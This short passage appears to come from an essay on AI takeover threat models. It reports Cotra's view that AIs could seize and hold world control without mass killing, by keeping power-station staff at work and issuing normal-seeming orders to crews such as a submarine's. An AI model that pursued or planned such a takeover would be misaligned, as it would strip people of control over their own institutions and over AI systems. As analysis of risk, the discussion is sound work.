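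Instead of striking or waiting, an AI worried about retaliation could take control without killing many people. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical work. Power stations would keep their staff, and a submarine crew still receiving normal orders would have no reason to fire.
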